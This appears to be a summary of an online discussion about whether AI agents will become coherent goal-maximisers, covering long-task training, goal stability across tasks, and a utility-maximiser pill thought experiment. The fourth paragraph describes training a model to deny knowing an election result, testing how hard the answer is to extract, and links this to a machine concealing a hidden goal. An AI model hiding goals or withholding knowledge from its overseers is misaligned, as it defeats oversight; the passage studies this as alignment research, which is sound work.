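The commenter's suggested reason was that capability mostly requires knowledge of the world, whereas coherence requires an agent to know and modify itself, and an agent with limited computation has to divide it between the two. People and language models also absorb a vast number of habits from others long before they can reflect on them, so they have many to sort out.

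Other participants questioned the examples. One said that coherence only means not taking actions that get you less of everything you want, and that highly effective people mostly meet this standard when they pursue a well-defined goal such as making money. Another argued that tasks require coherence whatever kind of mind performs them, because a project that takes months and involves many fields will fail if whoever is doing it keeps changing course. On this argument, AI companies are already selecting for coherence, since they are trying hard to raise their models' scores on METR's benchmark, which measures how long a task a model can complete.

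The first commenter largely accepted this but distinguished a process from the mind that takes part in it. Suppose a language model spends a month helping a bakery sell more cakes and another month helping a clinic persuade people to eat fewer. Each project may be coherent from start to finish without the model having any preference about how much cake people eat. The demands of long tasks are good evidence that machines will persistently pursue the goal of their current task. They are weaker evidence that machines will keep the same goals from one task to the next, as many warnings about advanced machines assume.

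Training for long tasks could also improve one kind of consistency and leave another unchanged. A participant who studies how well models keep secrets described training a model to deny knowing who won the 2024 US elections, then testing how hard it is for someone else to extract the answer. He expected extracting it to remain fairly easy, and saw no reason why smarter models would resist much better. A machine pursuing a hidden goal would need a related ability, since it could never reveal the goal.

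In the discussion of *Contra "Strong Coherence"*, one commenter expected agents to resolve the conflicts they notice among the things they currently care about. The commenter thought they would stop well short of maximising a single utility function, because their existing preferences would oppose the further changes to themselves. DragonGod asked those who disagreed whether they would take a pill that turned them into maximisers of one simple utility function. Someone who cares about her friends, her work and her garden may be glad to stop wasting money she could have spent on any of them, and still refuse the pill.
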